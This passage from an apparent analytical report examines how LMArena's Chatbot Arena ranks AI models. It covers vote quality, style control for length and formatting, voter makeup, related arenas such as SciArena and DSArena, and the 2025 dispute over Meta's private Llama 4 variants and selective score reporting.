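Arena also says that two models are tied if their ranges of ranks overlap, which is an even looser standard. For example, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 count as tied because both could be third, even though Carbon's lower limit of 1,516 is above Opus's upper limit of 1,513.

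### Checking the calculation

LMArena published the code that calculates the scores as a free software package called Arena-Rank, so outsiders can inspect it. The package includes the weights and the newer formula for margins of error, and it runs more than 30 times as fast as the old code. A short script can download about 140,000 votes released in July 2025 and produce a ranking from them.

This shows that the method does what Arena says it does, but nobody outside Arena can recalculate the live ranking. The 140,000 votes are about 1.5% of the 9.2 million behind the November 2026 scores. Arena releases only part of its data, partly to protect users' privacy, so outsiders have to trust that it collected and filtered the remaining votes properly.

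### The 2024 validation study

Chiang and colleagues also examined the quality of the votes. By January 2024 they had collected about 243,000 votes from 90,000 users on 50 models, or roughly 8,000 battles per model. English accounted for 77% of conversations and Chinese for 5%. Battles averaged 1.3 prompts.

The researchers used software to sort the prompts by topic into 600 groups, including poetry, programming, mathematics and medical questions. The largest group contained only about 1% of the prompts. Arena's prompts were therefore much more varied than a typical benchmark's, but that doesn't make them representative of how most people use AI.

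The topic can greatly affect the result. The researchers gave GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-2-70B 30 prompts on each of several topics and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the answers. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% on film recommendations. OpenAI made both GPT-4 and the judge, and 30 prompts is a small sample, but a 43-point difference is too large to be due to chance. A model's overall score therefore depends on the mix of topics users ask about.

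For the main check, the researchers randomly sampled 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and either Llama-2-13B or GPT-3.5 Turbo. Berkeley graduate students, acting as experts, judged the same answers without knowing which model had written them. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle. The table shows how often the judges agreed.

| Opponent of GPT-4 Turbo | Users and expert 1 | Users and expert 2 | Expert 1 and expert 2 |
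|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

The researchers concluded that the votes were of decent quality. But GPT-4 Turbo was much better than both opponents, and people who nearly always choose the same model will often agree by accident. In the battles with Llama-2-13B, users chose GPT-4 Turbo 81.2% of the time and the first expert chose it 89.4% of the time. If they had voted at those rates without looking at the answers, they would have agreed in

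0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 = 74.6%

of battles, slightly more than the 72.8% in the study. By the same calculation, the other three figures for users and experts are about 5 to 12 points better than chance. (Ties would lower the level of agreement expected by chance, so this comparison may be a little harsh.) On individual battles, then, the evidence that users and experts agreed is fairly weak.

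A ranking can still be right if many of the votes are careless, because random errors favour neither model, but the gaps between models will look smaller. If a fifth of users clicked at random, a model that would otherwise win 90% of its battles would win 82%. The real results fit this pattern. Users' votes put GPT-4 Turbo about 254 points ahead of Llama-2-13B, while the two experts' choices imply leads of 370 and 329.

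The study doesn't show whether users and experts would agree about two models 15 points apart, as many of today's top models are. With such a small gap, voters' shared preference for something other than quality could put the worse model ahead, and more votes would make that order look more certain without correcting it.

Chiang and colleagues expected most of their voters to be AI hobbyists and researchers, and they acknowledged that the votes measure helpfulness, not safety. When they looked at why users and experts disagreed, they found that some prompts had no single right answer, but they attributed most of the extra disagreement to users who had made mistakes or missed factual errors.

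## What Arena voters reward

An Arena vote records which of two answers one person preferred, but not the reason. One voter may have spotted an error in the losing answer and another may have liked the winner's headings, but the two votes count the same. If most voters share a taste, models whose answers suit it score higher.

### Long answers win

The best-documented preference of this kind is for longer answers. Scale AI, a data company with its own vote-based ranking, asks users of its chat application to compare answers from two unnamed models during ordinary conversations. Its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found that an answer 2,000 tokens (very roughly 1,500 words) shorter than its rival won only 20% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens longer won 67%.

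These are raw rates, so part of the difference may come from better models writing longer answers. In August 2024, LMSYS used Arena's votes to try to separate the effect of length from that of model quality. Users had been asking why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users expected from experience.

### How style control works

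LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) sets out the method, called style control. For each battle, software counts the tokens, headers, bold passages and list items in both answers. It turns each count into a relative difference:

style difference = (count in A − count in B)/(count in A + count in B)

Dividing by the sum of the two lengths makes 20 extra tokens matter more when the answers are short. The normalized difference is 0.02 between answers of 520 and 500 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 40 and 20 tokens. LMSYS then rescales the four differences so that their effects can be compared.

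The ordinary Bradley–Terry regression explains each vote only by the strengths of the two models. Style control adds a term for each feature:

ln(chance A wins/chance B wins) = strength of A − strength of B + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × header difference + γ₃ × bold difference + γ₄ × list difference

The software fits the models' strengths and the four γ coefficients together, choosing the values that make the actual votes most probable. As a result, votes that length can explain raise the length coefficient instead of the winning model's score.

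For example, suppose A beats B in 64% of the battles where A's answer is longer and 50% of those where it is shorter. Assume for simplicity that the longer answer always gets the same bonus. A 64% win rate corresponds to a lead of 100 Arena points, and a 50% win rate to no lead. Both results fit if A leads by 50 points apart from length and the longer answer gets a 50-point bonus (50 + 50 = 100 and 50 − 50 = 0). If A writes the longer answer in 90% of battles, it wins 62.6% overall. The ordinary method then gives A a lead of 89 points, while style control gives it a lead of 50.

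This works only because the lengths vary. If A's answer were always longer by the same proportion, we could not tell from the votes between these two models how much of A's lead came from length.

LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Features included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
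| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

With all four features included, a one-unit difference in length on the rescaled measure corresponds to about 43 Arena points, enough to raise a 50% win rate to 56%. A one-unit difference in lists corresponds to about 5. Lists seem to matter more when length is left out, probably because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

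The next table shows how six models' ranks changed after LMSYS adjusted for all four features. It has separate columns for all prompts and for the harder ones. Four of the six models start in sixth place because models could share a rank at the time.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
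| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

So the users who had wondered about GPT-4o mini were right to do so. But formatting affected Claude 3 Opus's rank more than length did. The model rose eight places when LMSYS adjusted for formatting alone and only two when it adjusted for length alone, so its plain layout had probably lost it votes.

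Scale AI found similar shifts a year later. After the adjustment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth in Scale AI's ranking, and OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first.

Arena at first published the style-controlled ranking beside the ordinary one. The style-controlled version seems to have become the default between April and August 2025. In April the company still contrasted its "overall" ranking with the style-controlled one. On 26 August, according to its changelog, Arena switched its ranking of models with web search back to the ordinary method because style affected votes differently there, which implies that style control was the default by then.

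### Padding and useful detail

Style control can't separate padding from added length that makes an answer better. LMSYS gives the example of a model that explains its reasoning step by step. The explanation makes the answer longer and may also make it more likely to be right, but the regression attributes both effects on votes to length.

In the example above, the adjustment cut A's lead from 89 points to 50. The lower figure is fairer if all the extra length is padding, and the higher one is fairer if all of it is useful. The votes are consistent with both possibilities and with anything in between, so a model that writes at length because it is thorough loses points it deserves.

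An experiment could settle the matter, for instance by showing a padded answer to randomly chosen voters and the plain version to others. LMSYS said in 2024 that it was looking forward to running randomised trials.

Waiting time raises the same difficulty. Users of Scale AI's ranking tended to prefer the answer that took longer to load, and Scale AI suspects that they associated the wait with more careful thought. Some of the slow models were doing more reasoning. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second to seventh, but readers who don't mind waiting have little reason to want that adjustment.

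### Tone and flattery

In April 2025 Arena extended the method to tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, using a Google model to sort answers into five classes, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every class except negative. Very negative answers did surprisingly well, beating negative ones 65% of the time. Arena attributes this to users who ask a chatbot to insult them and are pleased when it does.

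In the regression, tone mattered much less than length. The coefficients were 0.029 for a very positive tone and −0.026 for a neutral one, compared with 0.238 for length. Emojis had a slightly negative effect, close to zero. Adjusting for style and tone together lowered Grok-3 and an experimental Llama 4 model, and raised Claude 3.7, which had a more subdued style. Meta had customised the Llama model "to optimize for human preference", according to a statement from Arena reproduced in Willison (2025).

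Tone can correlate with quality, as length can. Arena's example of an answer with a negative tone responds to a riddle about Sally, who has three brothers, each with two sisters. The model scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl, then concludes that she has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter who rejected that answer may have objected to the rudeness, the mistake or both.

A cheerful tone is also different from flattery, which means praising users or telling them what they want to hear. The evidence that flattery wins Arena votes is thin. In a personal analysis of 140,000 Arena battles, Liu (2026) found that a flattery score did not predict which answer won. Word count was the strongest predictor among the style features. Together, those features predicted the votes only modestly, with a score of 0.656, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

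### Wrong answers that win

People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, which makes it hard for them to notice a confident mistake. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji tested this by adding flaws to answers and having raters, including crowd workers and experts, judge them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Because the researchers controlled the flaws, this is stronger evidence than a correlation in Arena's votes, although the raters were not Arena users judging answers to their own prompts.

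Surge AI re-examined 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one battle, the winning answer said that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, although the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In another battle, about a line from *The Wizard of Oz*, the losing answer correctly placed the line at Dorothy's arrival in Oz, while the winning answer placed it at her first sight of the Emerald City.

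Surge sells evaluation and training data produced by its own human raters, so it gains if customers lose faith in Arena's volunteers. The 52% disagreement rate it reports is also hard to interpret. If every vote had been a choice between two answers, coin flips would have produced about 50% disagreement, so Arena's votes would be no better than chance. Users and experts agreed much more often in Arena's 2024 validation study, but one model in each of those battles was far better than the other, and careful people often disagree when two answers are close in quality. Surge doesn't explain how it picked its 500 votes or how it counted ties.

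Arena filters out repeated prompts and users with odd voting patterns, so Surge's further claim that it has no quality control is wrong. Surge's narrower complaint, that Arena doesn't remove people for repeatedly missing false statements, is more reasonable, because a filter for arbitrary voting won't catch someone who consistently and sincerely prefers the more impressive answer.

### Who votes and what they ask

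LMArena reported that Arena collected about 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses in its first three months, or fewer than three votes per address. The platform now describes its users as enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, but doesn't give proportions. LMArena says in its *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) that it believes an open site will attract people who "accurately reflect the broader set of LLM users", though this is a hope rather than a finding. Chiang and colleagues had expected the users to be mostly hobbyists and researchers.

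Scale AI knows more about its voters than Arena does because it verifies them and allows one account each. Their median age is 31, and 89% have a college degree. Asia accounts for 32% of them, North America for 25% and Europe for 20%. English makes up 65% of prompts, a smaller share than in Arena's 2024 study, followed by Spanish (9%) and Japanese (4%). Scale's voters are better educated than the general public. Arena's may be too, but the two groups may differ in other ways.

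Most prompts from Scale's users are conversational. Coding makes up 12% of prompts and reasoning tasks 4%, and most prompts need no more than a high-school or undergraduate education. Claude models with extended thinking beat the same models without it on difficult prompts but had little advantage on easy ones, and there were too few difficult prompts to raise their overall ranking.

About a third of Arena prompts count as "hard", and 5.5% count as "expert" because they are specific and need deep reasoning. The company publishes separate rankings for expert prompts and for eight occupational fields, including software, law and government, medicine, and writing. These are often more useful than the overall ranking because the overall ranking depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose model X beats model Y on 60% of hard prompts and 47% of the others. X wins 51.3% of the time and ranks above Y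 if a third of prompts are hard, but wins 49.6% and ranks below Y if only a fifth are.

### Votes in the middle of a chat

In May 2026, Arena began counting battles it had created from ordinary chats, which changed its mix of prompts. According to Arena, the prompts in these battles tend to be longer and harder, and more of them involve coding or detailed instructions.

In these votes, users favoured the left-hand model and the company whose model they had just been chatting with. Without correction, the company bias would have helped the companies whose models people already chat with most, since those models write more of the earlier turns.

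Arena corrects for both with extra terms, as it does for length. The position term marks every battle that came from a chat, whichever models took part, and its coefficient measures the extra advantage of being on the left. The company term marks whether a model comes from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier turns. Scale AI had included a similar term in 2025 for the model a user was already talking to.

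The left-hand correction is easy to defend because an answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality. The company correction is less clear-cut because one coefficient removes two possible effects. Users may favour an answer that matches the tone of the conversation so far, which Arena is right to correct for. But someone who chose to chat with a Claude model may also like the way Claude models answer, and that is the kind of preference Arena is meant to measure.

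Arena discards these battles if the user skips the vote, so every battle it counts has a winner. The new votes may also spread the scores out slightly, since ties make models look closer together.

### Changing the voter or the task

An arena can also recruit different voters or control what they see, instead of correcting votes afterwards. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does both. Its voters are researchers, starting with a group of 102 from the natural sciences, healthcare, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences. They ask questions about the scientific literature, such as what makes large RNA molecules hard to study. A search system gives both models the same set of up to 30 relevant passages from papers, so the vote compares how well each model uses them. About a third of the questions ask for an explanation of a concept, and a quarter ask about the state of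 the art in a field.

SciArena also removes most formatting before anyone votes. It instructs the models to write plain text, and an OpenAI model then cleans up any formatting that remains, so one company's model edits every competitor's answers. SciArena therefore doesn't have to estimate the effect of headings and bold type, but the answers still differ in length.

By January 2026 SciArena had 20,832 votes on 47 models, with OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.1 models among the leaders. Votes split almost evenly between the two answer positions, 9,107 to 9,392, with no sign of the left-hand bias that Arena found in its chats. Zhao and colleagues also tested whether language models could replace the researchers as voters. The best automated judge, o3, picked the same answer as the human voter 65.1% of the time.

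Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, changed the task to data analysis. Users upload their own data with a question, and two models each produce a complete analysis with code, charts and a report averaging 13 pages. Over four months, 779 users cast 2,038 votes on 12 models. Claude Opus 5 came first, winning 88.5% of its comparisons, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

DSArena lets voters give one or more reasons for choosing the winner. Among votes with a reason, voters cited completeness in 61%, accuracy in 49% and better charts in 32%. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest score among votes where accuracy was cited, though it did not lead overall. Claude Opus 5 led on completeness and charts.

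The researchers then ran a regression much like style control, with nine features of each analysis. More figures, more tables and a longer running time each raised the chance of winning. A typical advantage in figures (one standard deviation) raised the win rate in an otherwise even match from 50% to 63%. Word count had no clear effect once the other features were included, unlike on Arena, where length mattered most. The running-time result calls for some caution, because the votes come only from completed comparisons and users who gave up on a slow analysis may be missing.

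As with length on Arena, a report with more charts may have a better analysis or may only look better. To find cases that would distinguish the two, Sun and colleagues had three language models judge 500 of the comparisons. In 37, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Human voters chose the more correct report in 15 of those 37 cases (40.5%), while the judges chose it between 68% and 78% of the time.

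The judges lead partly because they also decided which report was more correct. With only 37 cases, the 95% margin on the human figure is about plus or minus 16 points, so the voters may have done no worse than chance. Even though the voters were judging answers to their own questions about their own data, there is little sign here that correctness outweighed good charts.

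## Llama 4 and the dispute over private testing on Arena

A company that knows what Arena's voters like can train a model to suit them. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights anyone can download, but advertised the Arena score of an unreleased model, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which it had tuned for human preference. The experimental model reached second place, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Arena first published at the end of April. Arena later added the released version, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

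Arena blamed Meta for not making the customisation clearer. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Arena said that Meta's interpretation of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena released more than 2,000 battles for public review and promised to update its policy. AI News reports that Arena also apologised. The apology seems fair, since Arena had ranked a model that wasn't available to the public. Meta said that it had optimised the experimental version "for conversationality" and that it often tests several variants.

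The released Maverick was a decent model. The Decoder noted that score differences on Arena were often marginal, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page puts the model 15th of the 101 models then in its overall index. But the episode damaged Meta's credibility. When Meta published competitive scores for its next model, Muse Spark, a year later, Fortune (2026) reported them as subject to confirmation by independent experts and reminded readers that Meta had been caught manipulating benchmark results.

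### The audit

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) argued that the problem went well beyond one mislabelled model. It found that Meta had tested 27 private variants (unreleased versions under code names) on Arena shortly before the Llama 4 launch. Arena let companies see the results of such tests privately and publish only the one they liked.

Eight of the audit's 13 authors worked for Cohere, a company whose models Arena ranks. They disclose this and explain that the study grew out of Cohere's own experience. Cohere noticed that its Aya Expanse model was appearing in few battles, asked Arena about this in November 2024, and learned that some companies were testing several variants in private. Cohere releases the weights of many of its models, so it would gain from some of the reforms the audit proposes. Arena had its reputation to defend and later began selling to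 AI companies. Both sides had a stake in the dispute, but simple calculations can settle much of the argument.

The audit covers 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers. Most of the battles come from records that Arena had released publicly or shared with Cohere. Arena removes private variants from those records, so the researchers also wrote a script that took part in 5,864 battles between January and March 2025. The script asked both models who they were and who had trained them. It then asked something trivial, such as the capital of England, and voted for a tie. (Votes cast after such questions don't count, so the script shouldn't have affected the ranking.)

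Using this method, the researchers identified 64 private models from ten providers, including 27 from Meta, ten from Google and seven from Amazon. They found another 16 from Meta on Arena's separate ranking for models that can read images, bringing Meta's total to 43. They couldn't identify another 14 private models.

Models don't always identify themselves correctly. Several experimental systems built by Arena's own team said they were ChatGPT, and the researchers had to correct for that by hand. Two of Meta's 27 variants were identified from a single answer each, but most of the others named Meta or Llama dozens of times, and Arena didn't dispute the count in its reply.

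### Was private testing open to everyone?

Singh and colleagues call private testing an unstated policy that benefited a few preferred companies. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* answers that the organisation had published its rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024. It says that any provider could submit as many variants as it wanted if Arena had capacity, and that large companies submitted more because they developed more. It also says that LMArena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.

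The Cohere figure supports LMArena's reply less than it appears to, because Cohere had never tested privately before the audit and the researchers submitted variants as part of their experiments. In the same reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that providers may test multiple variants. This suggests the existing rules hadn't made that clear, even if they had been public for a year.

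The audit found no private models from academic labs. This fits the claim that only some developers knew they could test models privately, but it may also be because universities have fewer unfinished models to choose between.

The audit shows that Meta had the opportunity to publish its highest-scoring variant, but not that it did so, because the scores of the 27 variants remain private. The main technical dispute became how much a company could gain from that opportunity.

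### How much luck can add

If a company submits several equally good variants and publishes only the highest score, luck will on average inflate that score by

expected gain = e(N) × standard error

where N is the number of variants and e(N) is the average maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve. The standard error on an Arena score is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6.3 points after 3,000.

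| Equal variants tested | e(N) | Gain after 1,000 votes each | Gain after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Scores are close enough that these gains can change a model's rank. In November 2026, an extra 17 points would have moved a model from tenth place to third.

LMArena's own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points from 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. The table gives 14, but it ignores ties, which make scores less noisy. If a quarter of battles end in ties, the figure falls to about 12. Singh and colleagues calculate 17.7 points for the same case, but their formula uses √(2 ln N) in place of e(N), so it gives an upper limit rather than the average. The two sides' estimates of the effect of pure luck therefore differed by only about 7 points.

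The much larger numbers came from a simulation in which the variants actually differed in quality. According to LMArena, the audit claimed that private testing could add more than 100 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note arguing Arena's case, objects that this simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had simply chosen. A wider curve produces a bigger gain in the simulation, regardless of what happens on Arena.

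In the second version of the paper, dated 12 May 2025, a summary box puts the gain from testing ten variants at about 100 points, while the main text puts the gain from testing 20 at about 50. These figures can't both be right, because the best of 20 variants should on average score higher than the best of ten. The 100 is probably left over from the first version, since an appendix repeats the 50-point figure and explains the method behind it. The abstract of the later conference version gives no figure.

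A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires the variants' scores to have a standard deviation (typical spread) of about 27 points. That spread is an assumption, as LMArena objected, because nobody outside Arena and the companies knows how much the private variants differed.

### Two identical models, two scores

In March 2025 the researchers also tried private testing themselves, submitting the same version of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B twice under different names without telling Arena. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them.

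LMArena replied that the margins of error overlapped and that the researchers had left them out, although Arena had supplied them. The second version of the paper includes them. Each score had a margin of about 21 points, so the margin on the difference between two scores was about 30. Two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time.

LMArena is therefore right that the difference between the two scores was ordinary noise. But the researchers knew the two models were identical. Their point was that a company can pick the higher of two scores even when the margins of error overlap. With two identical models, this would raise the score by about 6 points on average.

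In a second test, they submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which Cohere had considered releasing. The two versions scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them. The margin of error on the difference is about 34 points, so the 38-point gap is just large enough to be significant. This result makes a 27-point spread between variants look plausible, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

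### When the variants really differ

*Feedback on Figure 7* criticises the audit for confusing luck with real differences between variants. A company that tests many versions and releases the best one offers a better model, at least for Arena's voters, and the note argues that helping companies find that model is part of a benchmark's job.

The two effects can be separated. Suppose a company tests ten variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each receives 1,000 votes. Chance error adds to the spread, so the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(20² + 11²), or about 23 points. The winner will on average score 1.54 × 23, or about 35 points, above the typical variant. The share of this lead that is real is

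real share = 20²/(20² + 11²) ≈ 77%

About 27 of the 35 points are real and 8 are luck. If the variants were identical, the lead would be 17 points, all of it luck.

New votes remove the part of the gain that came from luck, because the company can't choose them. If Arena drops the votes from private testing, the 8 points disappear at once, apart from ordinary noise. If it keeps the 1,000 old votes and adds 2,000 new ones, the average inflation falls to a third, or about 3 points. The 27 real points remain however many people vote. Singh and colleagues stress this, and count these points as bias too.

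That goes too far if the company releases the model that won, because the score then correctly describes how much Arena's voters like that model. The audit's better argument is about unequal opportunity. In one of its simulations, a company with a weaker family of models tests several and beats a company with a stronger family that submits only one. The second company may have had an even better version that it didn't know to release.

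The 27 points are also a gain in appeal to Arena's voters, which may come from style rather than correctness. A company choosing between variants with different strengths will pick the one these voters like. Meta's experimental Maverick was an extreme case, because Meta tuned it for human preference and then released a different model. New votes on the experimental version wouldn't have exposed the difference, so Arena had to test the released model.

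In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined how large a lead must be to count as evidence when nobody knows how many variants the company tried. Related variants share many errors, so testing 27 of them gives a company fewer chances at a lucky score than testing 27 unrelated models would. In the paper's examples, 27 related variants were equivalent to between 5 and 19 independent ones.

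If the standard error on a lead is 11 points, a company that tested one model needs a lead of about 18 points to pass a 5% significance test. With 5 independent tries it needs about 26 points, and with 19 it needs about 31. Related variants count as fewer independent tries mainly on fixed benchmarks, where they all answer the same questions. On Arena each variant gets different prompts and voters, so the chance errors should be nearly independent.

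Yang and Chen also checked 394 claims that one model on Hugging Face's old leaderboard was better than the model ranked just below it. Only three were statistically significant by an ordinary test, even before correcting for hidden variants. Private testing was therefore a secondary problem for most neighbouring models on that board, because the gaps between them were too small to show which was better.

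### Battles and data

Private testing also gives companies data on what Arena's users ask, because every battle sends a user's prompt to the companies whose models take part. Cohere received 5.9% of prompts when it had one variant on the site and 19.4% when it had three.

Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while the 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. These figures are shares of the battles, and they may understate the imbalance because a company that runs its own model sees every prompt sent to it, while a developer whose model runs on someone else's servers might have to ask Arena for a 20% sample.

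LMArena disputed the claim that open-source models accounted for only 8.8% of the data, and gave a figure of 40.9% for open models. The figures differ mostly because they rest on different definitions. The researchers count a model as open-source only if its licence has few restrictions, and put models such as Llama and Gemma in a separate open-weight group. In the second version of the paper, open-source models account for 8.9% of the data and open-weight models for 29.7%. Together they make up 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

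Arena didn't show all models equally often. On 31 January 2025, a private Google model called enigma appeared in 52 of the 152 sampled battles, or 34%. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 preview also reached 34% on 28 February. No model from Allen AI, a non-profit lab, got above 3.4% on any day.

These are each provider's highest daily rates, and choosing the maximum slightly exaggerates them, just as choosing the best variant exaggerates a score. Google also had far more models, so it had more chances at a high rate. But with about 150 battles a day, chance can't explain a tenfold difference.

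LMArena said it showed the best models more often to make the site more enjoyable. Under its policy of 27 May 2025, a new model had a sampling weight of 5 until it had 3,000 votes and a weight of 1 after release, while models in the top ten had a weight of 3. Giving new models extra battles makes sense because their scores are uncertain. Doing the same for leading models is harder to defend as measurement, and it gives more data to companies that are already ahead.

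### Training on Arena prompts

To test whether this data was useful, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion weights. Each version received the same amount of training, but Arena conversations made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data. They then compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, using GPT-4o to judge the answers.

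| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The audit describes the rise in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. Cohere's *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a summary for general readers, reports win rates 20–30% higher, which fits the same result measured in percentage points. The model went from losing about three times out of four to being about as good as Llama.

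LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with a language model as the judge, so the result is not evidence of a gain in Chatbot Arena itself. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. This supports their argument but doesn't settle it, because a test can rank ordinary models in the right order and still overrate one trained on very similar prompts.

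If people had voted exactly as GPT-4o did, the improvement would be worth about 204 Arena points, and the first 30% of Arena data would account for 154 of them. The true effect on votes could be much smaller, but the experiment shows that a model learns something specific from Arena's prompts, because performance on MMLU didn't improve.

Developers may be able to prepare for Arena even though users write new prompts every day, because some prompts repeat. In nearly 200,000 single-prompt conversations with Cohere's models, 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. From November to April, removing duplicates cut the number of prompts by about a fifth on average. Arena discounts the most common prompts, but a company with one month's prompts still has a good idea of what users will ask the next.

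### Models that stopped appearing

Arena also has to retire old models because it has a limited number of votes. Its software listed 47 models as retired. The audit found that 205 of the 243 public models averaged ten battles or fewer between 3 March and 23 April 2025, and described all 205 as silently retired.

The paper's count of 205 seems too high, because its percentages for each type of licence imply that 205 is the total number of inactive models, including about 38 that Arena officially retired. Arena removed the other 167 or so without an announcement, and 64% of those were open-weight or open-source. With or without an announcement, Arena had removed 80% of proprietary models and about 88% of the others, so the groups differed mainly in how often Arena announced the removal.

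In its reply, LMArena didn't contest the figure of 205 retired models and promised to mark retired models clearly. Its published criteria for retiring models were also vague. A model could be retired after 3,000 votes if its maker had two newer models in the same series "and/or" if more than three providers offered a better model at the same price or less. Many models were free to use on Arena, so it was unclear which price counted.

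Retiring a model can distort scores if users' questions change. Suppose model B beats model D in 90% of battles on one kind of task but only 20% on another, and users ask for the first kind one year and the second kind the next. With equal numbers of votes each year, B wins 55% overall and leads D by 35 points. If Arena retires D after the first year, only the 90% result counts and B leads by 382 points. In a similar simulation in the audit, with four models, retiring one changed the order of the ranking.

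The mix of languages in Arena's prompts did change. English fell from over 80% of prompts to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025, and Russian rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. But the simulated models had far more uneven strengths than most real ones, and Singh and colleagues don't identify any real model that was ranked wrongly because of model retirements.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" also warns that removing too many models could split the ranking into groups with no battles between them, so that scores could not be compared across groups. The Bradley–Terry method does have this limit, but it isn't clear that Arena has come near it, since new models join while older ones are still active, which links the two generations.

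### The five recommendations and the 2026 rules

Singh and colleagues dropped Meta's name from the abstract of the conference version but kept all their main findings in the accompanying slides. The table lists the audit's five recommendations beside the policy that Arena published on 30 April 2026, a year after the audit appeared.

| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|
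| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Results for unreleased models go privately to the maker, which can withdraw a model during testing | No |
| Set a public limit on private variants, such as three at a time | Any number, subject to the system's constraints | No |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary, open-weight and open-source models | Arena may retire a model for several reasons, with no balance between groups | No |
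| Choose the pairs that would reduce uncertainty most | Usually equal chances for public models, with more battles for new or leading ones | Partly |
| List all retired models | A public list | Yes |

Arena's biggest concession was one the audit hadn't asked for. In May 2025, LMArena decided that if a company had tested more than ten variants at once, the released model's score would be marked "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. A company could still test ten variants at once without getting the label. Arena now applies the label "preliminary" to the score of any model it tested anonymously before release. This is a better rule, but the label is removed once the model has "enough" fresh votes, and the policy doesn't define "enough" or specify whether votes from private testing continue to count.

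Arena has meanwhile lowered its minimum number of votes. In 2025 it normally tested a public model until it had 3,000 votes, or fewer if the result was already clear. The 2026 policy requires at least 1,000, though according to the policy models typically get more. With 1,000 votes each, the luckiest of ten equally good variants would score 17 points too high, compared with 10 points at 3,000 votes, so the preliminary label matters more than it did.

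A limit of three variants would cut the gain from luck to about 9 points and reduce how much data a company could collect through private testing. Arena guarantees only that every battle will include at least one public model and that at least 20% of battles will be between two public models, so up to 80% could include an unreleased model.

Publishing every private score would reveal companies' unfinished products, and some companies would probably stop testing on Arena. Arena could instead publish the number of variants without naming them or giving their scores. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask for this number and a record showing that the company finalized its list of candidates before seeing any results. They warn that the number alone proves little, because a company could keep making new variants in response to the votes.

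Other new rules directly address the Llama 4 case. A company may put a model on Arena up to two weeks before its general release, but it must publicly commit to the release and confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model from the ranking until it has tested the public version. The company must also keep the model available for at least 30 days. Once Arena starts testing a public model, the company cannot stop the test or prevent Arena from publishing the score.

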